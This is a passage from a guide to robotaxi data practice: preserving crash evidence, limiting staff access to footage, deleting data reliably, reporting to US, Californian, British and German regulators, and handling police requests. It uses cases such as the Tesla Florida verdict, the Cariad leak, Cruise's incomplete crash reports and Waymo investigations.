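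In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million in compensatory and punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom did not find "sufficient evidence" that Tesla had intentionally failed to produce the data, but ordered it to reimburse the plaintiffs for the cost of recovering the data. Electrek calls Tesla's conduct deception, and one of the plaintiffs' lawyers insists that it was intentional. The judge's finding is more reliable than either claim, but it does not explain how a company could lose track of the main evidence in a fatal crash for so long.

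Tesla asked Bloom on 29 August 2025 to throw out the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the award, and said it planned to appeal. The outcome of that motion and any appeal is worth checking before citing the verdict. The dispute over the data may have cost the company much more than the data recovery did. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute probably had a "significant impact on the verdict".

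The plaintiffs could recover the file because the police had the hardware. After a robotaxi crash, the operator may own the car, its computers and the server, and could repair the vehicle and wipe its drive before anyone files a claim. According to greentheonly, Tesla has also tightened access so much that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today. Encryption protects passengers if someone steals the car, but it also makes crash victims more dependent on the operator to preserve the evidence.

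### The first hours after a crash

An operator should write its crash procedure in advance and name someone on every shift who has the authority to stop data deletion. Helping injured people comes first, but the evidence work can start at the same time because most of it takes place away from the scene.

| When | What to do | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| First minutes | Lock the car's buffer and upload a copy | Deleting the car's copy after the upload |
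| First hour | Place a legal hold on all records of the crash | Holding only the crash clip |
| First hour | Find other fleet vehicles that passed the scene | Letting their buffers overwrite the footage |
| Before moving the car | Photograph it and note its software version and clock error | Sending it a software update |
| Before restarting any computer | Make a forensic copy of the drives and calculate a hash | Plugging parts into another car |
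| First day | Tell police and known claimants what data exist | Repairing the car or returning it to service |

The legal hold has to take effect within a day, because the car then overwrites its full sensor log under the schedule in the previous section. The hold should also cover unblurred originals, cabin footage, the trip record and the remote assistant's session. If it covers only the finished crash clip, investigators may be left with blurred video that doesn't show which way a pedestrian was looking.

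Footage from other robotaxis is easy to overlook. One that passed two minutes before the crash may have filmed a broken traffic light or a van blocking the view, but nothing would have triggered its recorder to save it. The operator can search its location records for cars that came within, say, 200 metres of the scene in the ten minutes before and after the crash, then set them to protect that part of their buffers.

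Staff must also time the shutdown carefully, because cutting the power too early can interrupt the recorder while it is writing, but leaving the computers connected may let an overnight update overwrite data. The operator should confirm that the file is complete, then block updates to that car and shut it down. A technician can then copy each drive through a write blocker, a device that allows reading but prevents changes. Engineers should work on the copies and leave the originals sealed.

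Before shutting the car down, staff should note the difference between its clock and a reliable time source, because investigators will compare the car's data with other records, such as traffic-light logs and emergency calls. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 28 metres in two seconds, so an uncorrected two-second error could place it on the wrong side of a red light.

Everyone who handles the car or its data should write down what they did and when. In the Florida case, Tesla had to withdraw a technician's account of an inspection because other evidence contradicted it. A log made that day would have shown which computer he switched on. If an examination might alter the hardware, the operator should invite the police and the injured person's representatives to agree on the method first.

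## Limiting staff access, securing the store and deleting for good

Hundreds of people may be able to open a fleet's everyday footage, while only a few handle the evidence from a serious crash. The operator has to decide who needs the footage for their work, keep everyone else out, and delete every copy when the retention period ends. Carmakers have failed to control access before. Tesla employees shared customers' videos for amusement, and Volkswagen's software company, Cariad, left location data from about 800,000 cars accessible to outsiders.

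### Who needs to see what

The table suggests a starting point for five groups of staff.

| Role | What the job requires | What it does not require |
|---|---|---|
| Remote assistant | Live exterior video from one car, for one request | Rider's name, earlier rides, usually the cabin |
| Support staff | Trip record of the ride in question, cabin video for a complaint or emergency | The same rider's other trips |
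| Engineer | Blurred clips, lidar, driving-software log | Names, accounts, exact addresses |
| Labelling contractor | The frames to label, blurred where the task allows | Location, date, a way to download |
| Crash investigator | Everything about one crash, including unblurred originals | Other rides |

Operators disagree most about what remote assistants may access. At the trucking company Aurora, assistants only give the vehicle information and advice, according to its reply to questions from the American senator Edward Markey, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). For that work, an assistant needs to see the road. Motional told Markey that its assistants can access only exterior sensors and cameras, not cabin video or sound. According to Waymo's reply, its assistants' tasks include checking whether a car is occupied or clean, which presumably requires a view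 of the cabin. Waymo gives assistants different tools depending on their certification, so it could restrict that view to the people who do those checks. There are no federal standards for remote assistance, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, so each company sets its own limits.

Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). Filling 70 posts around the clock takes nearly 300 people working 40 hours a week, so several hundred people, some of them abroad, may have accounts that give access to live video.

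Waymo says its staff may also watch a live trip in urgent cases (The Next Web, 2026). An operator should define "urgent" in writing, because otherwise a curious employee can apply it to any ride.

### Approvals, logs and separate stores

With role-based access, the operator attaches permissions to a job instead of a person. An engineer who moves to the support team loses access to the clip library that day. Roles alone are too coarse, because every support agent could still open every ride. The operator can narrow access further by linking it to an assigned task. Tesla told Markey that its remote assistants can connect to a car only when its software assigns them. Similarly, a support agent could open a ride only while a complaint about it is active.

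Staff should need time-limited approval to see data beyond what their normal job requires. An engineer investigating a braking fault might ask for unblurred video of one junction, get approval from a manager on another team, and lose access after eight hours. In an emergency there may be no time to ask a manager, so the software can let trained staff open the cabin video at once, provided they enter a reason and someone reviews the access the next day.

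An access log records who opened which file, when and why. It should cover searches and viewing as well as downloads, because an employee can photograph a screen. To stop staff from rewriting the log, the software can add to each entry a hash, the kind of digital fingerprint used for crash files, calculated from that entry and the hash before it:

**hashₙ = H(entryₙ, hashₙ₋₁)**

H is the function that calculates each entry's fingerprint, or hash. If someone alters entry 500, its hash changes, and every later hash stops matching. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the operator should send the latest hash to an outside party, such as its auditor, every hour. This exposes changes to old entries, but not a viewing that the software never logged. Someone also has to read the log and ask, for example, why an employee opened six rides from the same address.

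Trip records and footage belong in separate stores with separate keys. Each ride has a different random code in each store, and a small third table links the codes. An engineer who opens a clip may then see a rider's face but not the name, and a support agent can check a fare by name without seeing the footage. If a rider leaves a phone in the car, the agent's software can look up the link for that one ride and log the search. The separation works only if the engineers' copies also leave out exact times and places, as recommended earlier for training clips.

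### What went wrong at Tesla

Between 2019 and 2022, groups of Tesla employees shared images from customers' cars over an internal messaging system, according to nine former employees interviewed for *Tesla workers shared sensitive images recorded by customer cars* (Stecklow, Cunningham and Jin, 2023). One clip showed a naked man approaching a car, and another showed a Tesla hitting a child on a bicycle. Some of the employees who shared images were data labellers, who mark objects in training images. The reporters could not obtain any of the images or find out how common the sharing was, and some former employees said they had seen images shared only for legitimate work.

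Role-based access would not have stopped the labellers, because they needed the clips for their job. The main missing safeguard was a barrier to taking images out of the labelling software. Managers sometimes cracked down on sharing in public channels, but it continued in private chats. An operator can block downloads and screenshots, print the viewer's ID faintly across each image, and keep chat programs off labelling computers. May Mobility, another driverless car company, similarly keeps its remote assistants' phones out of reach and limits their computers to essential tools.

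Tesla also failed to hide locations from staff. Seven former employees said their software could show where a clip was recorded, although Tesla told customers that recordings "remain anonymous". Staff who outline objects in a clip, such as a garden hose in a garage, don't need the address. Hiding it would not have protected every owner, because what a video shows can also identify someone. Some employees shared a video of Tesla chief executive Elon Musk's white submersible sports car, which came from a James Bond film, parked in a garage.

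Employing labellers directly does not seem to help much either. Tesla first used a contractor, Samasource, which had about 400 people in Nairobi working for it in 2016. Tesla later hired its own labellers, and the sharing that Stecklow and colleagues describe took place among Tesla's employees.

Senators Markey and Blumenthal asked Tesla why its policies and technical measures had not prevented the sharing. In March 2026, Tesla told Markey that it stores all vehicle data in encrypted or de-identified form, and that the data are inaccessible unless there is a safety-critical event, the user consents or the law requires access. If Tesla applies these limits to labellers too, they would solve much of the problem. But labellers could see locations despite Tesla's earlier promise of anonymity, so anyone judging an operator should ask to see its access logs as well as its policy.

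### What went wrong at Cariad

The Cariad leak became public in December 2024, after an anonymous source alerted journalists and the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. Flüpke and Kreil, in *Wir wissen, wo dein Auto steht* ("We know where your car is"), counted 807,357 affected vehicles. The coordinates had six decimal places (accurate to about 10 centimetres) for 468,721 of them and one decimal place (about 10 kilometres) for the other 338,636. The leak also included more than 600,000 user records with names and email addresses, some with phone numbers and home addresses. The researchers could see where someone lived, worked and took their children to school, and which cars stopped at a brothel or an intelligence agency.

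Cariad had left a diagnostic function open to the internet that let outsiders download a copy of a running program's memory. A program's memory can contain the passwords it is using, and this copy held the keys to Cariad's storage on Amazon's cloud, according to heise online's *Stored in the cloud*. The technology journalist Steevens says it also held credentials for Volkswagen's identity service, which probably explains how outsiders could connect locations with names. Cariad said it had never merged the data in a way that identified individuals. That may be true, but keeping datasets apart doesn't stop outsiders from combining them if one file contains the keys to both.

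According to Flüpke and Kreil, Cariad forgot to switch off the diagnostic function, shorten the coordinates and disable one of the compromised passwords. Shortening the coordinates would probably have protected drivers best, because it works however an intruder gets in. Cariad said it collected the data to improve batteries. Engineers may need a car's rough location for that, to account for the climate, but they hardly need to know exactly where it is parked.

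Flüpke and Kreil also recommend encrypting all private data. Standard cloud encryption would not have helped, because the storage service decrypts files for anyone with a valid access key. Cariad would have needed to encrypt the data with additional keys that the exposed program never held. An alarm for large downloads might also have helped, since the 9.5 terabytes of location data would take about 21 hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

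Cariad responded within hours, and heise online reported that the company had found no sign of access by anyone other than the Chaos Computer Club. LfD Niedersachsen, the data protection authority in Cariad's home state of Lower Saxony, fined all offenders a combined total of about €705,000 in 2025, according to its annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025*, so any fine it gave Cariad that year was small for a carmaker.

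No similar leak from a robotaxi fleet seems to have become public by late 2026. The San Mateo case that Neuman reported was a dispute about a company watching its passengers. The closest recent case comes from ordinary ride-hailing. In November, Arghire (2026) reported in *Uber Data Breach Impacts 150,000 People* that hackers had stolen the names, addresses and driving licence numbers of 150,000 Uber drivers from an outside service provider. A robotaxi operator that sends rider data or footage to contractors takes the same risk.

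### Deleting every copy

Deleting a file from the main store may leave its contents recoverable for a time, as with the crash file in the Florida Tesla. Cloud services may also keep old versions or deleted files for several weeks. The operator has to switch these features off or count the extra weeks as part of the retention period.

Backups are more difficult, because engineers often cannot remove one ride without rewriting the whole backup. Operators can instead give every backup a fixed life:

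**last copy gone = deletion date + life of a backup**

If the operator deletes cabin footage after 14 days and keeps backups for 35, a copy can survive for 49 days, and the operator should disclose this in its privacy notice. If it restores an old backup, it must delete the same rides again, so it needs to keep a list of the codes of deleted rides, without names. Flüpke and Kreil suspect that the exposed Cariad files were backups from a larger pool. Backups therefore need the same access controls as the main store.

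Under the GDPR, the contract must require a contractor to delete or return the data when its work ends. A signed certificate of deletion is weak evidence that the data is gone, so it is safer to have contractors label images on the operator's own servers through a remote connection that blocks downloads.

Screen recordings are easy to forget when deleting driving data. May Mobility does not keep the raw data it streams to remote assistants after a session, but it records the assistants' screens throughout each shift for training and to improve its operations. One recording may cover many cars, so a search for a single ride's code might miss it. Deleting all screen recordings after a short, fixed period removes the need to search.

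Engineers also make new files from a clip, such as blurred copies, labelled frames and simulations. Motional says the routes its remote assistants review can become training data, so a brief remote session may leave a lasting record. Every derived file should list the codes of its source clips, so that deleting a clip also deletes the files made from it. Models already trained on the clip need the separate measures described earlier.

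### Destroying the key

An operator can also make all the stored copies of a ride's footage unreadable at once, a method called cryptographic erasure. The operator encrypts each ride's footage with a separate key before storing it, so the backups contain only the encrypted version. To delete the footage, the operator destroys the key. With a modern cipher and a 256-bit key, nobody can realistically recover the footage by guessing the key. At 32 bytes each, the keys for the 400,000 rides Waymo provides every week would fill only about 13 megabytes.

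The method fails if a copy of the key survives, perhaps in a backup of the key store or in a memory copy like Cariad's. It also does not erase footage that someone has already decrypted and saved elsewhere, such as screenshots or labelled frames. If one key protects a car's footage for a whole day, the operator cannot erase one ride without losing the others. Even with one key per ride, a legal hold on 40 seconds of video would preserve the entire ride, unless the operator encrypts those 40 seconds again with a new key and then destroys the old one.

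Deletion is somewhat less certain on outside servers. To ensure it, Pape and colleagues suggest using trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that shield data from the rest of the machine. They note that this depends on how much the service provider controls the hardware. An operator that rents its servers should therefore keep the keys on equipment that the storage provider does not run.

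### Testing whether deletion worked

To test deletion, an auditor picks past rides at random and looks for data that should have been deleted. In the schedule given earlier, the operator deletes cabin footage after 14 days but keeps trip records for a year. The auditor can therefore use the trip records to pick rides that took place at least two months ago, whose footage should also be gone from the 35-day backups. The auditor excludes rides under a legal hold only after seeing the order.

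The auditor then searches for each ride in every store, including backups, screen recordings, training sets and contractors' servers. Searching by car and time as well as by ride code is best, because a copy may have lost its code. If the operator uses cryptographic erasure, the auditor also checks that the key is no longer in the key store or its backups. Planting a few test files beforehand shows whether the search works.

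If a share p of rides has a surviving copy, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n rides is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%:

**n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)**

| Failure rate to detect | Rides to check |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A sample of 299 rides is enough only if the search finds every surviving copy. If it finds only 80% of them, the auditor needs 373. To allow for one failure and still conclude that the rate is below 1%, the auditor has to plan for 473 rides from the start.

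Even if an auditor finds no failures in a sample of 299 rides, the failure rate could still be just under 1%. In a fleet that provides 400,000 rides a week, that would mean almost 4,000 rides a week with footage that should have been deleted. The sample could also hide a contractor that handles 2% of rides and never deletes anything. It would include only about six of that contractor's rides, which the auditor might mistake for isolated errors. Each contractor therefore needs its own sample.

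The auditor should also take a separate sample of rides that passengers have asked the operator to delete, because staff may handle these requests by hand. Waymo warns that it may refuse part of a request for legal or security reasons. Where an operator has done so, the auditor should check that it recorded the reason and deleted everything the reason did not cover.

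## Giving data to safety regulators and cities

Companies must give safety regulators some records before the date set for deleting them. Routine reports cover ordinary operation, such as miles driven, and are due on fixed dates. Incident reports follow a crash or a breakdown. Investigators can also demand anything they consider relevant to a suspected fault, including video. Routine and incident reports are mostly text and numbers and reveal little about passengers, but a demand may include footage of an injured child and records that are three years old.

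### The federal crash-reporting order

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, has required companies that make or run automated vehicles to report crashes. The current version of the requirement, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It applies only to companies NHTSA has named, and there were 106 of them in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026).

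The order covers a crash if the automated driving system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. The company must report the crash within five calendar days if anyone, inside or outside the robotaxi, dies or goes to hospital, if an airbag inflates in any vehicle involved, if a vehicle needs towing, or if a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.

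The company must report less serious crashes by the 15th of the following month. This report must include any crash likely to have caused more than $1,000 of damage. Below that amount, the company must report a crash only if its car was the sole vehicle involved or struck something. For example, it must report a crash that causes $600 of damage if its robotaxi bumps a parked van, but not if the van backs into the robotaxi.

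The five-day deadline runs from the day the company has notice of the crash, and an unverified complaint, news story or lawsuit counts as notice. Support staff need a quick way to reach the safety team, because the deadline starts running when one of them opens a message saying "your car hit my bike". The order also covers crashes that a robotaxi allegedly contributed to without touching anyone, for example by braking so suddenly that the driver behind swerved into a wall.

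Companies that report late, incompletely or untruthfully face civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. At the maximum daily rate, a company would reach the cap in almost 14 years with one missing report, or in 50 days with 100.

### The demand to Waymo after a car hit a child

At about 8.30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old pupil crossing the road in a school zone in Santa Monica, California. The car had just dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The NTSB is the federal board that investigates the causes of transport accidents, and its inquiry is separate from NHTSA's.

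A Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school, causing minor injuries, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). Waymo told NHTSA about the collision the day it happened and filed the required report on 28 January, the last day allowed. On 28 January, NHTSA also opened investigation PE26001, which covered an estimated 3,067 vehicles. It wanted to find out whether the car had been cautious enough near a school at drop-off time, including whether it kept to the speed limit, and what it did after the impact.

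NHTSA then sent Waymo 12 requests, most of which appear in Waymo's reply. The table shows some of these requests and the records an operator would need to answer them.

| What NHTSA asked for | Records the operator needs |
|---|---|
| All video from 30 seconds before contact to the end of the crash event | Sensor log, including the time after impact |
| The same scene with the car's planned path and the movements it predicted for others | Driving-software log |
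| How often each vehicle had passed through a school zone, or picked up or dropped off there | Route history, or a running count |
| Complaints, claims, lawsuits and citations over three years | Support and legal files |
| When a car asked for remote assistance, where the assistant was and how long the signal took | Remote assistance log |
| Software changes over three years, and those possible in the next 120 days | Engineering records |
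| Tests and analyses, including drafts | Engineering records |

The crash event includes anything relevant to safety that happens after the collision, such as the car coming to a stable stop. If the car did not stop, the video must run for at least 30 seconds after contact. An operator that saved only the 30 seconds before impact required by California's recorder rule could not comply.

The school-zone count covers each vehicle's whole time on public roads, but the schedule given earlier deletes trip records after a year. Keeping every route for years to produce a count like this would be excessive, because each car can instead add one to a counter whenever it enters a school zone, without storing any rider's name or address.

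Complaints are harder to plan for, because NHTSA can ask about incidents that caused no crash. In December 2025 it sent Waymo a similar letter, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), about robotaxis that passed stopped school buses. For incidents outside the crash-reporting order, NHTSA asked for video from 30 seconds before to 30 seconds after each possible traffic violation, and for all video of any remote assistant's involvement. An operator that deletes ordinary clips after 30 days would have nothing to send unless it had saved them earlier. Operators should therefore place a legal hold on the relevant minutes of footage after each complaint about dangerous driving.

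An investigation can also last much longer than an ordinary retention period. Reuters' *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reports that an earlier one took 14 months. It began with 22 reports, including 17 collisions, and NHTSA closed it without further action, citing two recalls by Waymo. The school-bus inquiry was still open in November 2026, and NHTSA was examining whether Waymo's software fix had worked, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

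Before sending footage, the operator should check that it matches the request, mark the personal data in it and record a hash of every file. It should send unblurred originals if it still has them.

### What Cruise left out

In the San Francisco crash of 2 October 2023, described earlier, the Cruise robotaxi stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet. Cruise staff met regulators the next day and played them video of the crash.

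California's DMV said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, the DMV withdrew Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused the video before the dragging. In January 2024, a law firm hired by Cruise found that staff had meant to play the full video and rely on it to show what happened, but that a poor internet connection had interrupted it in some meetings and nobody from Cruise had mentioned the dragging aloud.

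Cruise also left the dragging out of written reports it filed under the federal order, which a bad connection cannot explain. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, fined the company $112,500. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, and in November it admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine to avoid prosecution. Together these come to about $2.1 million, which is small compared with the loss of the business. Cruise never regained its driverless permit, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis.

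An operator should give regulators the complete file, with a written timeline that states the worst facts plainly. If staff play the video in a meeting, the regulator should already have its own copy.

### California's reports

The California DMV announced its new rules on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules replace "disengagement" reports, which recorded when the automated system switched off or a test driver took over, with the reports in this table. The details come from the California Assembly Transportation Committee.

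| Report | What counts | What the company reports |
|---|---|---|
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it | Speed limit, minutes stopped, attempts to move it, whether it blocked emergency services or rail tracks, whether other cars in the fleet stopped too |
| Hard braking, test permits only | Speed falls by at least 3 metres per second, with braking above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, where the limit is 35 mph or more | Location, the type of object that triggered the braking, speed lost |
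| System failure | A test driver takes over because of a malfunction | Each instance |
| Miles travelled | All driving under a test or deployment permit | Total distance |
| Crash | Crashes under either type of permit | The same format as the federal report |

The definition of immobilisation is narrow. A stop that ends when a remote assistant advises the car would not count, even if it had blocked a street for 20 minutes. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. But the cars eventually finished their trips and returned to the depot.

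The hard-braking report also leaves out cars carrying the public under a deployment permit and roads with a 25 mph limit, which include many school streets.

The mileage figures fill a gap in the federal data. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that companies do not have to report how far their vehicles travel, so its crash counts cannot show which fleet is safer. If one fleet has 100 crashes in 50 million miles and another has 20 in 4 million, the first has more crashes but a lower rate, two per million miles compared with the second fleet's five.

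After a police officer issues a notice of noncompliance, the driverless equivalent of a traffic ticket, the DMV can also request video of the stop and data on speed, braking and steering. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The car in the earlier schedule overwrites its full sensor log after a day, so it should save the data as soon as police stop it.

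The quarterly reports due under SB 1246 from July 2028 will cover more of the kinds of events seen during the power cut. Besides blocked roads and fleet-wide failures, they will include requests from emergency officials and how quickly the companies' technicians reached the scene. The DMV must publish summary statistics and may share records with the Public Utilities Commission, according to CalMatters.

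### Objections from companies and states

An earlier version of the federal order gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes. Companies complained that this required weekend staffing and made errors more likely. NHTSA accepted the complaint, explaining in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that its own follow-up often began several days later anyway and that most companies contact it immediately after a notable crash.

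The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), asked for five business days to file a report instead of five calendar days. NHTSA refused, pointing out that companies can file early and correct a report later. With a holiday weekend, five business days could stretch to eight calendar days, and evidence may disappear in that time.

The cost of reporting looks modest. NHTSA estimates that each report takes two hours and that the whole system costs about $2.4 million a year, or roughly $22,000 for each of about 110 companies. Large fleets will pay more than the average. The present cost may be lower than estimated, because NHTSA assumed 5,425 crashes a year involving automated driving systems, while the California Assembly Transportation Committee counted 927 in the year before its June 2026 hearing.

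State officials have the opposite complaint. In *Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators* (2026), AAMVA objects that the order now misses minor crashes in which another vehicle hits the robotaxi. If a robotaxi repeatedly fails to move out of the way of reversing vans, the pattern could reveal a fault in its detection software, even if no single bump causes $1,000 in damage. AAMVA overstates the gap at one point by suggesting that costlier crashes also go unreported unless the robotaxi was alone or hit the other vehicle, but the order covers any crash above $1,000.

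NHTSA replied that reports of minor bumps had rarely been useful and that it also reads complaints and news reports. It rejected proposals to collect data on near misses and mileage because of the extra work. That objection is weaker for mileage, since operators already know how far their cars drive and California collects the figure. NHTSA could also ask for a monthly count of minor bumps without requiring a full report on each.

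Some people wanted independent checks of the reports companies submit. NHTSA said that verification would delay the reports, and that it already compares them with police reports, news coverage and complaints. That is reasonable for a first report, but Cruise's omission shows the danger of relying on a company's summary, so regulators should also get the video after a serious crash.

### Trade secrets and public release

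NHTSA publishes the crash reports every month as a data file, after removing the day of the crash and the last six digits of the vehicle's identification number. Companies can ask the agency to withhold three other items as confidential business information: the version of the automated system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash.

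Outsiders need these items most. Nobody can see whether crashes increased after an update without knowing the software version, and it is hard to tell what happened in a crash without the written account. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) note that redactions limit what the public can learn from federal records of crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems.

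The company must justify each confidentiality claim and bracket the exact words in the written account that it wants withheld. But NHTSA keeps the material confidential until its chief counsel decides, so even a claim that fails delays publication.

NHTSA intends the rest of the form to be public. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that business information counts as confidential under the federal freedom of information law at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. NHTSA therefore states in the order that it makes no such promise for anything outside the three items.

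A company can also go to court to keep a regulator from releasing its information. In January 2022 Waymo sued California's DMV to stop it from releasing parts of Waymo's permit application, which someone had requested. Waymo argued that details such as how its cars handle emergencies were trade secrets, and a Sacramento judge sided with the company the following month.

Some secrecy is justified, because a rendering of the paths the software considered could help a rival copy it. But the fact that a car was driving in rain it was not designed for reveals almost nothing about how the software works, and it matters a great deal to anyone judging the crash. An operator's rules could limit confidentiality claims to technical details and require a lawyer to give a reason for each passage bracketed as confidential.

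### Access for states, cities and researchers

NHTSA cannot share the withheld material with anyone else, including state governments, so a state that wants it must require the company to provide it. AAMVA asked NHTSA to add a field showing whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, although the form already has one. State officials overlooked it, perhaps partly because companies can have that answer withheld.

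Cities often have to collect their own evidence. In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority used 911 calls to document robotaxis blocking traffic when it asked the state to reject Waymo's expansion. The calls probably covered only a fraction of the incidents, since few people would call 911 about a stopped car. In Austin, the school district documented 19 cases of Waymos passing stopped school buses. Tanya Topka, an NHTSA official, then emailed Waymo to ask about them (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025).

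Under SB 1246, if a fleet-wide failure may create a traffic hazard or hold up emergency services, the company must immediately tell the affected Californian cities where its cars are and what state they are in. City attorneys can sue to enforce some of the bill's requirements, according to CalMatters. Neither provision requires the company to give cities its passengers' trip records. Hourly counts of pickups on each street would be enough for a city planning loading bays.

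Researchers can download the federal crash files, but they don't include mileage and may lack the three withheld items. NHTSA says research is not the order's main purpose, though the agency will consider ways to make the data easier to use.

### Britain and Germany

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government make data sharing a condition of putting a self-driving vehicle on the road. Investigators can demand information from the company responsible for the vehicle or from a licensed operator. Withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime, and a senior manager can be personally liable as well as the company. Separate inspectors will investigate incidents to find their causes without assigning blame. The government aims to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. Much of the detail depends on regulations.

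In Germany, the Federal Motor Transport Authority can require a driverless vehicle's keeper to hand over stored data even if there has been no crash. Section 1g of the Road Traffic Act gives it this power so that it can monitor whether the vehicle is operating safely. The authority may share non-personal data with universities and public bodies for purposes such as accident research. This gives researchers broader access than they have in the United States, but the stored data need not include camera footage, which NHTSA can demand. The current text of section 1g may differ from this description.

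### Whether federal law could override state reports

An operator in California reports to both the DMV and NHTSA. NHTSA wants federal rules to replace what it calls an "onerous patchwork" of state laws, and plans to turn its order into a permanent regulation. The regulation alone would probably not end California's reporting requirements. Existing federal law bars a state from setting its own standard for any aspect of vehicle performance that a federal standard already covers, but a duty to report stopped cars is not a standard for how vehicles perform.

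Congress could also override state reporting rules. The House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act in 2017, but the Senate did not. It would have barred states from regulating the design, construction or performance of automated vehicles. The House began considering a new version in 2026. A ban limited to those subjects might leave state reporting rules in place, but one that also mentioned data or reporting could remove them. Operators should check the bill's current wording and status before changing what they collect.

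If the federal government drops its crash-reporting order, California's rules require companies to keep reporting crashes to the DMV in the same format. An act of Congress that banned state reporting would override this requirement.

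## Answering police requests for footage and trip records

Police usually want a fleet's data because a robotaxi happened to pass a crime scene or carry a suspect, so most people in the footage have nothing to do with the case. In the United States, the kind of legal document police bring determines who has reviewed the request and how easily the company can refuse it.

### Five ways police get data

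| Route | Who approves it | What police must show | Whether the company can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | A prosecutor, grand jury or agency, usually without a judge | The records are relevant to a lawful investigation | It can ask a judge to cancel or narrow it |
| Court order | A judge | Depends on the law behind the order, often less than for a warrant | It can ask the judge to change it |
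| Search warrant | A judge or magistrate | Probable cause, and a specific description of what police will search | Only by challenging it in court |
| Emergency request | The company | A danger to life or of serious injury that leaves no time for a court | Usually yes |
| Voluntary disclosure | The company | Nothing | Yes |

Probable cause means a fair probability that the search will produce evidence of a crime. The company holding the evidence does not have to be a suspect. In an emergency, police can sometimes search without a warrant, even if the company objects.

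Court orders vary the most. Under the federal Stored Communications Act, for example, a judge can order a phone or email company to hand over some records if police give specific reasons to think the records are relevant, which is a lower standard than probable cause. The act covers communications and remote storage services, so it may not apply to video that a robotaxi company records for itself.

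### The third-party doctrine, *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant to conduct one. But not all evidence gathering counts as a search. Under the third-party doctrine, people lose much of their constitutional protection for records they have voluntarily given to a company. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to a customer's bank records in 1976 and to dialled phone numbers in 1979, reasoning that the customer had taken the risk that the company would pass them on.

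The court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* in 2018. Police investigating a series of shop robberies had obtained a suspect's phone location records from a wireless carrier without a warrant. The court held that obtaining seven days of such records was a search. It reasoned that they are far more revealing than bank records and that, because modern life requires a phone, people hardly choose to share them. It did not decide whether police could obtain records covering a shorter period without a warrant.

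The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, police obtained a geofence warrant, which requires a company to identify phones that were in a certain area at a certain time. Google first gave police data, without names, on 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union during one hour. It then supplied two hours of movements for nine of them, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

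The court held, six to three, that this was a search, even though the data covered only two hours. Justice Kagan, writing for five of the six, reasoned that a single visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally can reveal a great deal, and that police could pick those hours from a database of everyone's movements. The sixth, Justice Gorsuch, relied on property rights, treating the location history as Chatrie's own belongings.

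The court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have ruled it invalid because police chose which users to examine more closely without going back to a magistrate. The police had first asked for further data on all 19 users, and shortened the list only because Google insisted. A company's objections can therefore protect people even after a judge has signed a warrant.

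### Phone locations, trips, cabins and streets

These cases suggest different answers for different kinds of fleet data, though none of them involved a robotaxi. *Chatrie* applies most directly to the phone location data that a robotaxi app collects. Police should now need a warrant for that data, however short the period it covers.

A trip record is harder to classify. It can show a ride from someone's home to a clinic, and the *Chatrie* majority wrote that people do not give up their privacy by doing ordinary things on their phones. Booking a ride is one of those things. But the record describes a car on public roads, and the rider gave the company the addresses so that it could provide the service. Justice Alito's dissent compares Google to a travel agency that keeps a log of a customer's road trips, which a grand jury could once have obtained by subpoena. In 2022 a federal appeals court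 covering California applied the third-party doctrine to location data that Los Angeles collected on electric scooter trips. Courts may reconsider that ruling after *Chatrie*. For now, an operator has good grounds to insist on a warrant for routes and addresses, but police can probably still get a name and payment details with a subpoena.

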